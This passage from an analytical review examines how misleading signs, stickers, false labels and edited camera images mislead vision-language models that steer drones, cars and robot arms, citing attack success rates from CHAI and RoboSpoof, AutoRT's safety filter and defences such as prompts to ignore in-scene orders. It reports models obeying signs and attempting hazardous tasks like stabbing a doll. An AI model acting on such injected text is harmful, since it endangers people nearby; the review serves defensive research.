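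Whether the original robot is safe from stickers is a separate matter. Iranmanesh and Liu state that DETIC isn't vulnerable because it doesn't use a shared space for images and language. This is not how Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022) describe DETIC in *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*. For each region of an image, DETIC computes a vector f and then a list of scores:

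scores = W f

Each row of W is CLIP's text vector for one class name. Training keeps these rows fixed and adjusts the image side of the detector until its vectors match them. DETIC therefore compares images and phrases in a common space.

A better reason to expect DETIC to resist stickers is that it does not use CLIP's image encoder, which gives CLIP its ability to read. Zhou and colleagues trained DETIC's image side separately, on photographs with outlined objects and photographs with class labels. They also did not train it to imitate CLIP's image vectors, a method used for an earlier detector.

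In one experiment that supports this view, they replaced CLIP's text vectors with vectors from FastText, a model trained only on text. On object classes for which DETIC had seen no outlines in training, its detection score fell from 24.9 to 19.2 out of 100, but it still recognised many of these objects. The text vectors therefore seem to serve mainly as fixed targets for the image side to match, and using CLIP's vectors this way would not by itself teach a detector to read.

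DETIC could still have learned some reading from its own training photographs, which may include packaging and signs. One version also learned from web images, with class names taken from their captions. This may reward reading signs, as CLIP's training does. Zhou and colleagues report no test with misleading words in the image. Azuma and Matsui misled a different detector, RegionCLIP, whose image encoder is fine-tuned from CLIP's, so their result does not carry over to DETIC.

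DETIC is probably harder to mislead than CLIP, but none of these studies shows that it is immune. Even if it were, relying on it alone would have a drawback, since Yenamandra and colleagues blame its misnaming of objects for many of the original robot's failures. Iranmanesh and Liu dismissed the obvious test, running the original robot past the same stickers, saying it would give "a null result by construction". But the result depends on what DETIC's image side has learned, and they could have measured it with 59 more runs.

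## Trials on physical machines: signs and altered camera images

Iranmanesh and Liu ran their robot tests with stickers and knives only in a simulator. Two other projects used real machines, though each was only partly physical. One put printed signs in front of a small robotic car, but ran its drone tests in simulators and its main driving test on photographs. The other had AI models control two real robot arms, but misled the models by editing the camera images rather than changing the objects on the table.

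### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on four systems that rely on a vision-language model's decisions. They ran each system with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, such as an order to proceed when the correct order was to stop. In the landing and driving tests, that answer is the command the vehicle would act on. This measure is stricter than Ling and colleagues' check for a target word.

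The attacker in these tests knows the vehicle's task and its model's prompt, and can test signs on the same model in advance. The team used software to choose words and colours that worked across several views, so the success rates are for carefully prepared signs.

The table gives the rates in percent, first without a sign and then with one. The first three rows are for images that were not used to prepare the signs.

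| Test | What the model saw | GPT-4o, without → with | InternVL, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulated streets | 0 → 91.0 | 15.0 → 66.5 |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated roofs | 0 → 71.4 | 21.9 → 52.2 |
| Driving | Street photographs with a sign added by computer | 2.1 → 81.9 | 33.1 → 51.3 |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | Real camera images of a printed sign | 4.3 → 87.8 | 17.4 → 54.3 |
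| Small car, sign beside the obstacle | Real camera images of a printed sign | 4.3 → 92.5 | 17.4 → 42.1 |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer by mistake with no sign in view. On the driving photographs it did so a third of the time, so adding the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made such mistakes, but signs misled it more often than they misled InternVL in every test. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, which would fit the *SCAM* finding that adding a note to the image did not reduce the accuracy of some weak CLIP-style models.

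The team collected "over one hundred images" in total for the drone and driving tests. It divided them among three tasks, with separate sets for preparing and testing the signs, so each of the first three rows is probably based on a few dozen scenes at most.

### The police car: a false label

CloudTrack is software that finds a described object in a drone's camera images. A detector picks out candidates, such as every car in view, and a vision-language model then checks each one against the description. In this test, the drone was looking for a Santa Cruz police patrol car. The simulated streets contained two cars, neither a police car, so the model should have rejected both. When the team put the police department's name on one of them, GPT-4o accepted it as the patrol car in 91% of the new images, compared with none of the images without the lettering.

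This is plainly a false label, but it differs from the "toy" sticker on a blade because people rely on lettering to tell one town's patrol car from another's. One of the paper's examples had an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. The model at first rejected the police car, sensibly, because it had no identifying markings, then accepted the sports car once it had the right words on it. A person watching the drone's video might have made the same mistake. They would have had more reason to doubt the light-coloured cars that the team chose because they did not look like police cars, but the paper does not give a separate rate for those.

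The introduction to *CHAI* reports a success rate of up to 95.5% on CloudTrack, but the paper's results table lists 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, both on the images used to prepare the lettering. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave 92% as the highest rate in the whole study when they presented the paper at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. The paper doesn't explain the 95.5% figure, so 92% is the better one to use.

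Lettering in plain colours, such as black on white, still worked 86.5% of the time with GPT-4o. This result is more relevant to ordinary labels than those of the other tests, because people rarely tune a label's colours to a model.

### The landing roof: a false claim about safety

In the landing test, a drone in trouble had to choose between an empty roof and one crowded with people. A sign on the crowded roof made GPT-4o choose that roof in 71% of the new images.

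The appearance of the sign mattered much more here. On the images used to prepare the signs, plain colours reduced GPT-4o's rate from 73% to 26%. The choice of words mattered even more. With the tuned colours but a word proposed by the *SceneTAP* software, the rate was 6%. This result is also a partial control, since it shows that a brightly coloured sign with writing on it isn't enough to divert the drone.

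Signs tuned for a single camera view worked on 84% of the views they were tuned for, but on only 48% of new ones. An attacker who doesn't know where the drone will be therefore does better with a sign tuned for many views.

The team also ran the landing as a continuous flight in another simulator, with one clear roof and one that had debris on it. With no sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. The team then attached a sign to the roof with debris that falsely labeled it safe, and the drone went there in 92% of runs. The drone followed the same flight path each time, so this is the rate for repeated approaches to one pair of roofs.

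The sign in the flying test made a false claim about the roof, so it is closer to a false label than to an in-scene instruction. Unlike the police car, the roof was visible. In the paper's example, the model's explanation described the other roof as looking empty, but the model still chose the one with an explicit indication of safety. A person who could see the debris would presumably have trusted what they saw over the sign.

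### The driving photographs: in-scene instructions

The driving test used DriveLM, a system that gives a vision-language model a series of questions about six images from cameras around a car and then has it choose an action. The images came from nuScenes, a public collection recorded by a test vehicle on city streets. Burbano and colleagues chose scenes in which a wrong command could lead to a collision, and added signs with in-scene instructions, such as orders to turn or move ahead. In one scene, GPT-4o first chose to brake, partly to avoid pedestrians, and then chose to turn left towards people who were crossing.

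The team treated the model's most common answer over eleven runs without a sign as the correct action. The success rate therefore measures how often a sign changed the model's usual answer to the one the attacker wanted, not how often the new answer was dangerous.

Some of the striking findings are single examples. In one photograph, a sign failed in one set of colours but worked in another with the same word. In a scene with a real stop sign, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign instead. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. People nearby might be less likely to recognise a foreign-language sign as an attack, but the paper gives no success rates for languages other than English.

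To test the effect of rain, the team applied a digital filter to the drone images after adding the signs. GPT-4o's rate stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for tracking. InternVL's rates rose by about ten points on both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make signs more persuasive, so the rise probably reflects the uncertainty in these rates.

### The small car: printed signs in front of a real camera

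Only the tests with the small robotic car involved a physical machine. The car had a camera at the front, and a second car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The team printed signs with an instruction to go forward and placed them either on the second car or beside it. They varied the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the second car and 93% with the sign beside it.

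Burbano and colleagues define success as a command that makes the car drive forward and collide. However, they describe measuring it with photographs taken with and without the sign, and they don't report a count of collisions. The safest reading is that the rates are the share of real camera images for which the model output a command to drive forward. The rates are still useful evidence because they show that the signs worked despite distortion, poor light and imperfect printing.

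For the comparison without an attack, the team removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank sign would have been a better control, for the same reason that *SCAM* used blank notes. But the landing test suggests that the words cause most of the effect, so a blank sign would probably have changed the results little.

These rates are much higher than GPT-4o's average on the sorting table. The software that tuned the signs may account for part of the difference. The task matters too, because the car's model received no command about whether to stop or go. Drivers should also obey many road signs that neither the car's owner nor its passenger put there. A model that has learned this may give more weight to an order beside a road than to one on a table.

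In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the car in front and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The sign was an order, and the model obeyed it, but the explanation used it as evidence about the road. If the explanation is accurate, a rule against taking orders from signs might not have helped, because the model did not describe the sign as an order.

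*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the study, lists self-driving cars, robots and drones among the systems that may be vulnerable. The caution is justified because the physical evidence is limited to one small car in one kind of situation, with two models that companies have since replaced or improved on.

### A computed pattern did worse than words

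Burbano and colleagues also tried a computed pattern on the landing test, using the open model LLaVA-1.6. A pattern covering 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the landing area, raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 10%. One covering 64% raised it to 40%, but would be too large to hide on a roof.

The comparison with signs isn't exact, because the sign tests used different models. A better method of computing the pattern might have had a larger effect. Still, words have a practical advantage for an attacker, since they can work without covering most of the picture.

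### RoboSpoof: real arms and edited images

Robocurve, an American company that tests the safety and skill of robots, has general-purpose AI models control robot arms directly. Its September 2026 test, RoboHarm, used unaltered camera images. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the hazardous task in 158 of 160 trials, excluding those for a task that involved stabbing a doll. Fable refused all 20 of its doll trials, and Astra refused none.

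For RoboSpoof, which it announced in November under the title *You Can't See Everything*, Robocurve changed what the models saw. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the setup. Five models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, took turns controlling a pair of arms with three low-resolution cameras. All ran at their highest reasoning settings. The five tasks were:

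- stabbing a baby-like doll with a knife
- putting a power strip in water
- pouring water into a toaster
- mixing two dangerous chemicals
- pouring a drink that actually contained bleach

The researchers used three versions of the camera images. The first was unaltered. The second was blurred, to imitate an unclear lens. For the third, the researchers used AI to disguise the hazard, so that the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had labels like those of ordinary drinks. Each model attempted each task 12 times with each version:

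5 models × 5 tasks × 3 versions × 12 repeats = 900 trials

ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of trials in which the models tried to carry out the hazardous action.

| Camera images | Attempts out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 | 27.0% |
| Blurred | 263 | 87.7% |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 | 97.0% |

The 97% figure measures how far a refusal depends on the camera, and is weak evidence about the model's judgement. In the doll task, as ASCII explains, the command was to stab the object on the table, with no mention of a doll. When the images showed an apple, the model received a reasonable command and no evidence of danger. A person who could see only those images would probably have gone ahead too. The 27% figure with unaltered images is more worrying as evidence about judgement, because the hazard was visible.

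That 27% is also far below the RoboHarm rate. The two tests used different tasks and only partly similar sets of models, so the gap doesn't establish that models became more careful in the two months between them. Arab 48 also mentions that models had instructions against harmful tasks, which might explain some of the refusals.

### Which results involve a false label

Only part of RoboSpoof concerns labels. Turning a doll into an apple replaces the whole object, which a sticker could not do. The bottles are much closer to a false label, and to the household example of cleaning fluid in an old lemonade bottle. Robocurve reports that the models attempted some tasks, including the production of toxic gas, in every trial. If this refers to trials with altered images, as seems likely, the models tried to mix the chemicals in all 60 trials in which the bottles appeared to hold drinks.

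This is the most direct evidence so far that a misleading label can lead a model to attempt something dangerous with real robot arms. But the labels existed only in the edited images. A printed label can be creased, turned away from the camera or too small for a low-resolution image, so the same trial with stickers on the bottles might have had a lower rate of dangerous attempts. That trial would be more relevant to a home, however, because someone can put a sticker on a bottle without tampering with a camera.

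Arab 48 says the attacks are possible without breaking into the robot's software. This is plausible for the blur, since grease on a lens might do the same, but much less plausible for the edited images. To turn a doll into an apple in the video, an attacker would need access to the images somewhere between the camera and the model. Robocurve itself calls this "video tampering".

People also gave every command in RoboSpoof, so none of the models started a hazardous task on its own. The experiment did not test whether a robot that chooses its own tasks would ever propose stabbing an apple or mixing two drinks.

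### What the blur adds

Blurring the images introduced no false word and no false object, but it raised the number of attempts from 81 to 263. Altering them raised it to 291. Compared with the unaltered images, the blur therefore produced

(263 − 81) ÷ (291 − 81) = 182 ÷ 210 ≈ 87%

of the increase that the disguise produced. A robot can evidently become much less cautious just because it has lost sight of the reason for caution.

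This affects how to interpret experiments with misleading labels. A label may cause an error because the model treats it as true, or because it covers or outweighs the evidence of the hazard. RoboSpoof's blurred images help to separate these two causes, as the blank notes did in *SCAM*, but less precisely, because blurring removes detail from the whole image while the disguise replaces particular objects. The 28 extra attempts with altered images are also a poor measure of the false content's effect, because only 37 of the 300 trials had no attempt after blurring, which left little room for an increase.

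The blur could have worked in at least two ways. The models may not have recognised the doll or the toaster, and so had no reason to object. Or they may have suspected what the objects were but continued because they weren't sure. Asking the models to name the objects in the blurred images before acting would help to distinguish these explanations. In the first case, the robot needs a sharper image. In the second, it could in principle stop and ask about an object it can't identify. Its failure to do so is a problem even when nobody is attacking it, because lenses get dirty in kitchens and a robot's own arm can block its view.

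### Differences between the models

Robocurve reports that altered images could mislead every model it tested. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, likewise notes that even the most cautious of the five could not fully protect itself. The totals allow a more exact statement. Each model had 60 trials with each version of the images. With the altered images, only nine trials out of 300 ended without an attempt. Even if all nine belonged to the same model, that model attempted

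60 − 9 = 51 of 60, or 85%.

So no model resisted the disguise much. The models could have differed more on the blurred images, where 37 trials ended without an attempt. If all 37 came from a single model, that model made an attempt in only 23 of its 60 trials, or 38%.

The totals are least informative for the unaltered images, where differences between models matter most. An overall rate of 27% could mean that each of the five models attempted about a quarter of its trials, or that one attempted nearly everything and the rest very little. The contrast between Fable and Astra on RoboHarm's doll task makes large differences plausible, at least for some tasks. For the same reason, the 300 trials with each version are closer to 25 model-task pairs tested 12 times each than to 300 independent results.

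### From an attempt to an injury

RoboSpoof counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. In RoboHarm, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80. The tests also used a doll, so they show that a model would direct a knife at something that looked like a baby, but they don't measure how often a person nearby would be hurt.

Slow movement gives people time to intervene, but robots may become faster. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a separate Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After changes to the software but not the model, it succeeded in all 10 and took a median of 4 minutes.

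Newer models also control robots better, though unevenly. In a simulated humanoid benchmark from late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. But none of the nine models tested got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put five dishes in the rack. Their clumsiness still prevents many household accidents, including those a misleading label might cause, but relying on it as a safeguard would be unwise.

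### Signs and signals on public roads

Researchers arranged every scene in CHAI and RoboSpoof, so neither shows how often misleading signs or labels occur in ordinary use. Burbano and colleagues do mention events on public roads, but in those the vehicles had trouble with instructions they should have followed, and nobody was trying to deceive them. They point to online videos in which autonomous vehicles struggle to respond to flaggers, the people who direct traffic around roadworks, and cite a news report that a construction worker's hand signals confused a Waymo self-driving taxi. The paper does not say whether a vision-language model made the decisions in those vehicles.

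## What changes when the robot chooses its own tasks

In every experiment so far that used misleading text or images, a person or a benchmark fixed the task in advance. No published experiment appears to have put a false label or an in-scene instruction in front of a robot that proposes its own tasks. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical robot. One of its five categories is injection, but its tasks are also fixed in advance. The case for expecting trouble with self-chosen tasks is therefore an inference from robots that follow commands and from the design of AutoRT.

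### The argument and its premises

The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scene text can change a model's description of a scene.
2. The robot builds its task proposals from that description.
3. The check against the safety rules judges the same description, or words taken from it.
4. A hazardous task can therefore pass as a harmless one.

There is good evidence that text in a scene can change how a model describes it. Li and Chen's handwritten signs made two models misdescribe a real office, home or neighbourhood in more than half of the frames. But the effect depends on the model and the scene. In one case from Burbano and colleagues, a person held up a sign telling a car to go on, and GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians. None of the label tests covered PaLI or FlexCap, the two models the AutoRT team tried for describing scenes. Two of AutoRT's prompts also introduce the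 scene text as five descriptions of the room. If one of the five mentioned a blade, the model that proposes tasks would have some evidence against the other four.

In AutoRT, the language model that proposes tasks receives only text, so its proposals depend on how the scene is described. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) exploits the same dependence in robots that follow commands. The attacker controls one component that reports on the scene and writes the goal into its record as a false fact instead of a rival command. This can make the robot handle the wrong object. Because the attack begins with a false record, it doesn't show how often a sticker would produce one. Nagaraja and colleagues skipped the same step by typing their text straight into the planner's observations. Not every robot proposes tasks from text alone. PlayWorld's model writes its instruction directly from the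 image, so it might detect the blade as well as the sticker.

AutoRT's rule check receives only the wording of each task. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, in which somebody tells a robot to deliver a cake but the package is really a bomb. They conclude that no set of rules can catch this if the robot has no trustworthy signal about what the package is. The rule check's limited input is a weakness of AutoRT's particular design, and an engineer could give it the camera image too.

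The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold in the same episode. Multiplying the published error rates wouldn't show how often that happens, because each rate comes from a different system and a different kind of text. Iranmanesh and Liu traced the effect of a wrong name through to a grasp, but in a simulated robot that had been told to fetch something.

### AutoRT's test in hazardous scenes

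Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes where they had put things the robot should leave alone, including sharp items, people and lifelike toy animals. They used three prompts for proposing tasks. One contained the rules, one left them out, and one asked for unsafe tasks and gave examples. The proposals then went through a filter with the rules, a filter without them, or no filter. The table shows what share of the remaining tasks were both safe and feasible.

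| Prompt for proposals | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules | Unsuitable tasks caught by the filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

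(For the last cell, the paper prints 26 of 39. Only 15 of the 50 tasks were unsuitable, and 10 of 15 gives the same percentage and agrees with the rest of the row.)

Adding the rules to the proposal prompt raised the share of suitable tasks from 18% to 70% before any filtering. A filter without rules had almost no effect. Ahn and colleagues report the best results with rules at both steps, which holds for the number of suitable tasks that survived filtering (25, compared with 13 and 8). Even with both, 5 of the 30 accepted tasks were unsafe or infeasible, and the filter rejected 10 suitable ones. The test used only five scenes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

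The paper mentions no false labels among the hazards. The closest example is the toy animals, which are harmless but look like something the rules forbid. The blade with the "toy" sticker is the reverse, a dangerous object labeled as harmless. Misjudging the blade is much more dangerous, because a robot that mistakes a toy dog for a real one will just leave it alone.

One of the paper's examples shows why the missing test matters. The scene contained scissors and a fire extinguisher, and the prompt for unsafe tasks produced ten proposals, five of which mentioned the scissors. The filter without rules accepted all five, while the filter with rules rejected them and cited the rule on sharp objects. The only task the filter with rules accepted was for a human operator to turn the fire extinguisher and check its label. The filter could identify the scissors only from the word "scissors" in the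 proposed tasks. Repeating the experiment with a "toy" sticker on the scissors would have tested the whole argument with little extra work.

### One blade under three descriptions

Suppose AutoRT finds the craft-knife blade with its sticker on a tabletop. The table shows how the system would handle the blade under each of three descriptions. AutoRT's published prompts support parts of this account, but nobody has run the test, so the outcomes are inferences.

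| Step | "A toy" | "A knife labelled 'toy'" | "A knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An ordinary tidying or picking task | Probably none, but a task might call it a knife or a toy | Probably none, because of the rule on sharp objects |
| Rule check | Accepts the task | Probably rejects "knife" but accepts "toy" | Probably rejects any task that gets this far |
| Execution | The robot reaches for the blade, unless a human operator refuses | Usually none, but the same as for "a toy" if the word "knife" is lost | Usually none |

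The description "a toy" contains nothing that would trigger the rule on sharp objects. AutoRT proposed tasks involving toys during its tests, such as picking a toy up from a table and putting it in a storage bin. The filter would probably accept such a task, since it accepts "Pick toy" in its worked examples.

What happens next depends on who or what carries out the task. A human operator would see the blade and presumably refuse. The scripted picking routine looks for the object again by name and stops if it can't find it, so the sticker would have to work on both the model that lists the objects and whatever locates "toy" in the scene. If there were a real toy nearby, the robot might pick that up instead. Otherwise the gripper would come down on the blade, close, and try to lift it 25 cm. A thin blade lying flat is hard to grip, so the attempt might do no more than scratch the table.

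AutoRT could leave the word "knife" out of a task even when it starts from the most accurate description of the object, "a knife labelled 'toy'". The filter depends on the language model to include that word. It would probably reject "Put the knife in the drawer" but accept "Put the toy in the box", although the model that described the scene made no mistake. The risk may be greatest with the scripted routine, whose short tasks leave little room for a qualification.

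With "a knife", the rules apply at both steps. Rejection is likely but not certain, given that the filter missed a third of the unsuitable tasks in the hazardous scenes when both prompts contained the rules. (Some of those were probably infeasible rather than dangerous.)

A description can also be too vague to help. When FlexCap described the scenes, one resulting task was to pick up "the blue and yellow object". If the model described the blade as a small grey object, the task could pass the rule check even without a sticker. An experiment on false labels would therefore need to include unlabelled blades, to separate errors caused by the sticker from those that happen without it.

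### Hazards that a model has to see

A rule check that received the camera image might catch the blade even if the description called it a toy. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark offers some evidence on how well models recognise hazards in pictures. Sermanet and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table, to frames from cameras on robots and on people doing everyday tasks. A model then wrote instructions for each scene, and people labelled many of the instructions as desirable or undesirable. The validation set has 1,311 instructions for 50 scenes.

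Many of these questions can be answered without the picture, since some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, are dangerous in most rooms. The team therefore put together by hand a smaller set of 159 instructions that a model can judge only by looking at the image. In one example, the instructions are to place paper, or a finger, under the object in the photograph. With no added rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the reference answers 83.6% of the time, but that figure combines image questions with text-only ones. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google's robotics model has a strong understanding of safety in ASIMOV's scenes. Google also trained that model on questions of this type, so the result is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar hazards.

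Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a check on a robot whose main model an attacker had taken over. The second model received images of seven driving situations and the dangerous command given in each. With no rules or special prompting, it judged five of the seven correctly, and several versions with rules got all seven right. In those tests, the false content was in the command and the images were accurate. A misleading sticker would put the false content in the images, so the second model would receive the same misleading word as the first. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules are not enough unless the camera inputs are trustworthy.

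In the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, models have to point at objects in a generated image while respecting a stated limit. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that models pointed at something the limit ruled out in 38.6% to 75% of 164 cases. Many of the limits concern weight or the shape of the gripper, so these rates don't measure how often models overlook a dangerous object such as a knife. A more relevant result is that GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in written scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. If that pattern also holds for objects on a table, a wrong name would be very harmful, because models would recognise risks better from an object's name than from its appearance.

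The labels in ASIMOV-2.0 are all true warnings. One category tests whether a model recognises hazard symbols, such as those for corrosive substances, and the right response is to accept the label as true. Training a model to do well on these questions could also make it more likely to accept a false label, although Jindal and colleagues did not study this.

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it tests, among other things, whether an agent asks a person for help when it is uncertain about the scene. Asking for help would be a good response to a knife labelled "toy". *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists payload, reach and uncertainty as the benchmark's subjects, and neither summary mentions false labels.

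### With no command to contradict the label

An operator's command can protect a robot from a misleading sign. In Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting-table experiment, generic signs never worked when the command already specified the destination. In AutoRT, the slot for an operator's command contains "N/A" by default. A robot without a command has nothing to check a false label against, so false labels may affect it more than they affected the planners in the sorting experiment. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

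When Ahn and colleagues filled the slot with guidance such as a request for gardening tasks, 61% of the proposals were relevant to it, compared with 28% without the guidance. A note on the wall might steer the proposals in a similar way if the scene description quoted it. The effect would probably be smaller, because the prompt includes an instruction to follow whatever is in the slot but no such instruction for the description.

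A robot that looks for its own tasks also visits many places that nobody has prepared for it. AutoRT could start work in a new environment within a day, and the only change to its code was new driving limits. To vary the tasks, the team gathered more than 100 objects, including plastic toys, and scattered a different selection around the robots each day. An unfamiliar "toy" on a counter would therefore not have looked suspicious in the scene description. Even if only one scene in 10,000 contained a dangerously misleading label (an invented figure), AutoRT's 77,000 episodes would have included about eight such scenes.

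### Recordings with the wrong name

AutoRT stores each attempt so that other models can learn from it. If a sticker causes AutoRT to misname an object, the error could therefore affect robots that never saw the sticker.

Ahn and colleagues trained RT-1, an earlier control model, on an equal mix of its old data and AutoRT's recordings. Its success at picking things up from different heights rose from 0 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24, and at wiping from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. When they used only the recordings that human operators had made, success at picking fell back to zero. The numbers are small, but the autonomous recordings appear to have been useful, even though no person had vetted their tasks first.

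Suppose the robot does lift the blade, and the system stores the recording as "pick toy". The paper describes the training as filtered imitation, which normally means that only successful attempts are kept. This recording would then stay in the data as a success, unless the person judging the outcome noticed the blade. A model trained on it might learn that blades count as toys, or, since the sticker is visible, it might learn to reach for whatever has the requested word on it, much as CLIP learned to use signs and captions. Both are guesses. One bad recording among tens of thousands would probably make no difference, but the effect could be larger if robots kept returning to the same mislabelled object.

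### Why most bad proposals would come to nothing

Someone who wants to hijack a commanded robot can target a likely task, such as fetching a cup. A robot that picks its own tasks is harder to target, because the attack works only if the robot chooses a particular table, lists a particular object, proposes a task with it, and then draws that task at random from the ones that pass the filter. This protects less against an attacker who would be satisfied with any accident, and not at all against unintentionally misleading labels, which have no target.

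The random draw also protects less if the sticker stays in place. Suppose the scripted routine always has three accepted tasks to choose from, and one of them is to pick up the blade. The chance that the robot draws it at least once in n visits is

1 − (2/3)^n

which is 33% for one visit and 87% for five. Real visits would vary more than this, but discarding a proposal often only postpones the problem.

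Human supervision is a stronger protection, but an uneven one. Operators checked the task before each demonstration they gave and could refuse it, but they carried out only 3,060 of the 77,289 episodes (4%). In the rest, the main human safeguard was a supervisor watching several robots, up to eight if they stayed in one place.

In a fleet with AutoRT's precautions, people would probably remove the blade before the robot arrived, or stop the robot when it reached for the blade. Self-chosen tasks therefore seem to add little risk there, at least from hazards that people can recognise. With nobody watching, a home robot would carry out the task involving the blade unless it happened to draw a different task at random or was too clumsy to succeed.

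People are much less help with the cleaning fluid in the lemonade bottle. Staff clearing a room of unsafe objects would probably leave the bottle on the counter. If AutoRT then proposed pouring the lemonade into a glass and passed the task to a human operator, the operator would have no reason to refuse.

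## Safeguards around the model, and what they cost

Changes to CLIP itself reduce the effect of a misleading word but don't eliminate it, and they transfer poorly to models that answer in text. Without changing the model, a robot's designers can also alter the image before the model receives it or check the plan before the robot acts. Most tests of these safeguards in 2026 used instructions placed in the scene, so there is less evidence on how well they work against false labels.

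### Three measures on the sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their sorting experiment with three safeguards, one at a time. They tested each against the same twenty attack notes, with the same commands and layouts, in 1,800 trials per model.

The simplest safeguard was an instruction at the start of the model's prompt to ignore instructions in the scene and follow only the operator's task. It came with a warning that the workspace might include printed text.

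Another measure checked the finished plan in a separate call to the same model, which received the photograph, the command and the plan, but no record of the first call. The model judged whether the plan followed the command. If it judged that the plan did not, it returned a corrected version, which the team scored.

The last measure changed the photograph. A program detected any writing and covered it with a plain colour before the planner received the image.

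| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore orders in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Masking all detected text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the notes were easy for a text detector to find because they were printed and always in the same place. Handwriting, a creased label or a word at an angle would be harder to detect. The planner might fail to read some of that writing too, but the experiment can't show how often the detector and the planner would miss the same text.

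The separate check removed 85% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 90% of those on Gemini. Most of the remaining successes on Gemini came from notes that gave safety as their reason, and most of those on GPT-4o came from claims of authority under the full-rule command. The check receives the same photograph as the planning call, so the note can influence both.

Both the check and the instruction refer the model to the operator's command. A robot that proposes its own tasks may not have one. In AutoRT, for example, the slot for a command is normally empty. The check could instead compare a proposal with the robot's standing rules, but that would be a different test, and its success rate is unknown.

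Neither measure offers much protection against a false label. A plan to put the "toy" blade in the toy box follows the operator's command, so it passes the check. The instruction to ignore orders in the scene doesn't cover a sticker that reads "toy", because the sticker isn't an order. In *SCAM*, a general warning about typographic attacks barely changed the answers. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), prompting the model to describe the picture in more detail helped slightly more, reducing the loss of accuracy from a misleading word from 24.1 to 19.7 percentage points.

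### Why the instruction helped GPT-4o least

The instruction removed nearly 99% of the successful attacks on Gemini but only 75% of those on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues connect this difference to how each model resists notes without the instruction. Gemini often mentioned and rejected a note in its explanations, and an instruction about notes reinforces that response. When a note failed to mislead GPT-4o, the model's explanation usually didn't mention it, and the team argues that the instruction competes with this silent handling.

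Qwen's results don't fit that explanation well. Its explanations also omitted most of the notes that failed, yet the instruction stopped all of the roughly 90 attacks that had succeeded on it. GPT-4o's omissions also involve attacks that would have failed anyway. When an attack on GPT-4o succeeded, the model's explanation almost always mentioned the note, so overlooking notes can't be why these attacks needed a stronger defence.

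About 120 attacks still succeeded on GPT-4o when it was instructed to ignore orders, and half of these came from two notes under the full-rule command. One contained the false claim that the correct basket was out of service, and the other forbade its use. Each worked in all 30 trials. GPT-4o may have treated the first note as a fact about the table, which the instruction didn't cover. This explanation fits the second note less well, unless the model took the ban as a sign that something was wrong with the basket. An easy way to test the explanation would be to try an instruction that covered claims as well as orders.

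### What masking hides

None of the three measures lowered the models' accuracy on the sorting task when the only note was the harmless control. But sorting plastic fruit requires no reading, so the experiment could not measure the main drawback of masking. Samarakoon and colleagues mention warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging and medication as cases where a robot may need to read.

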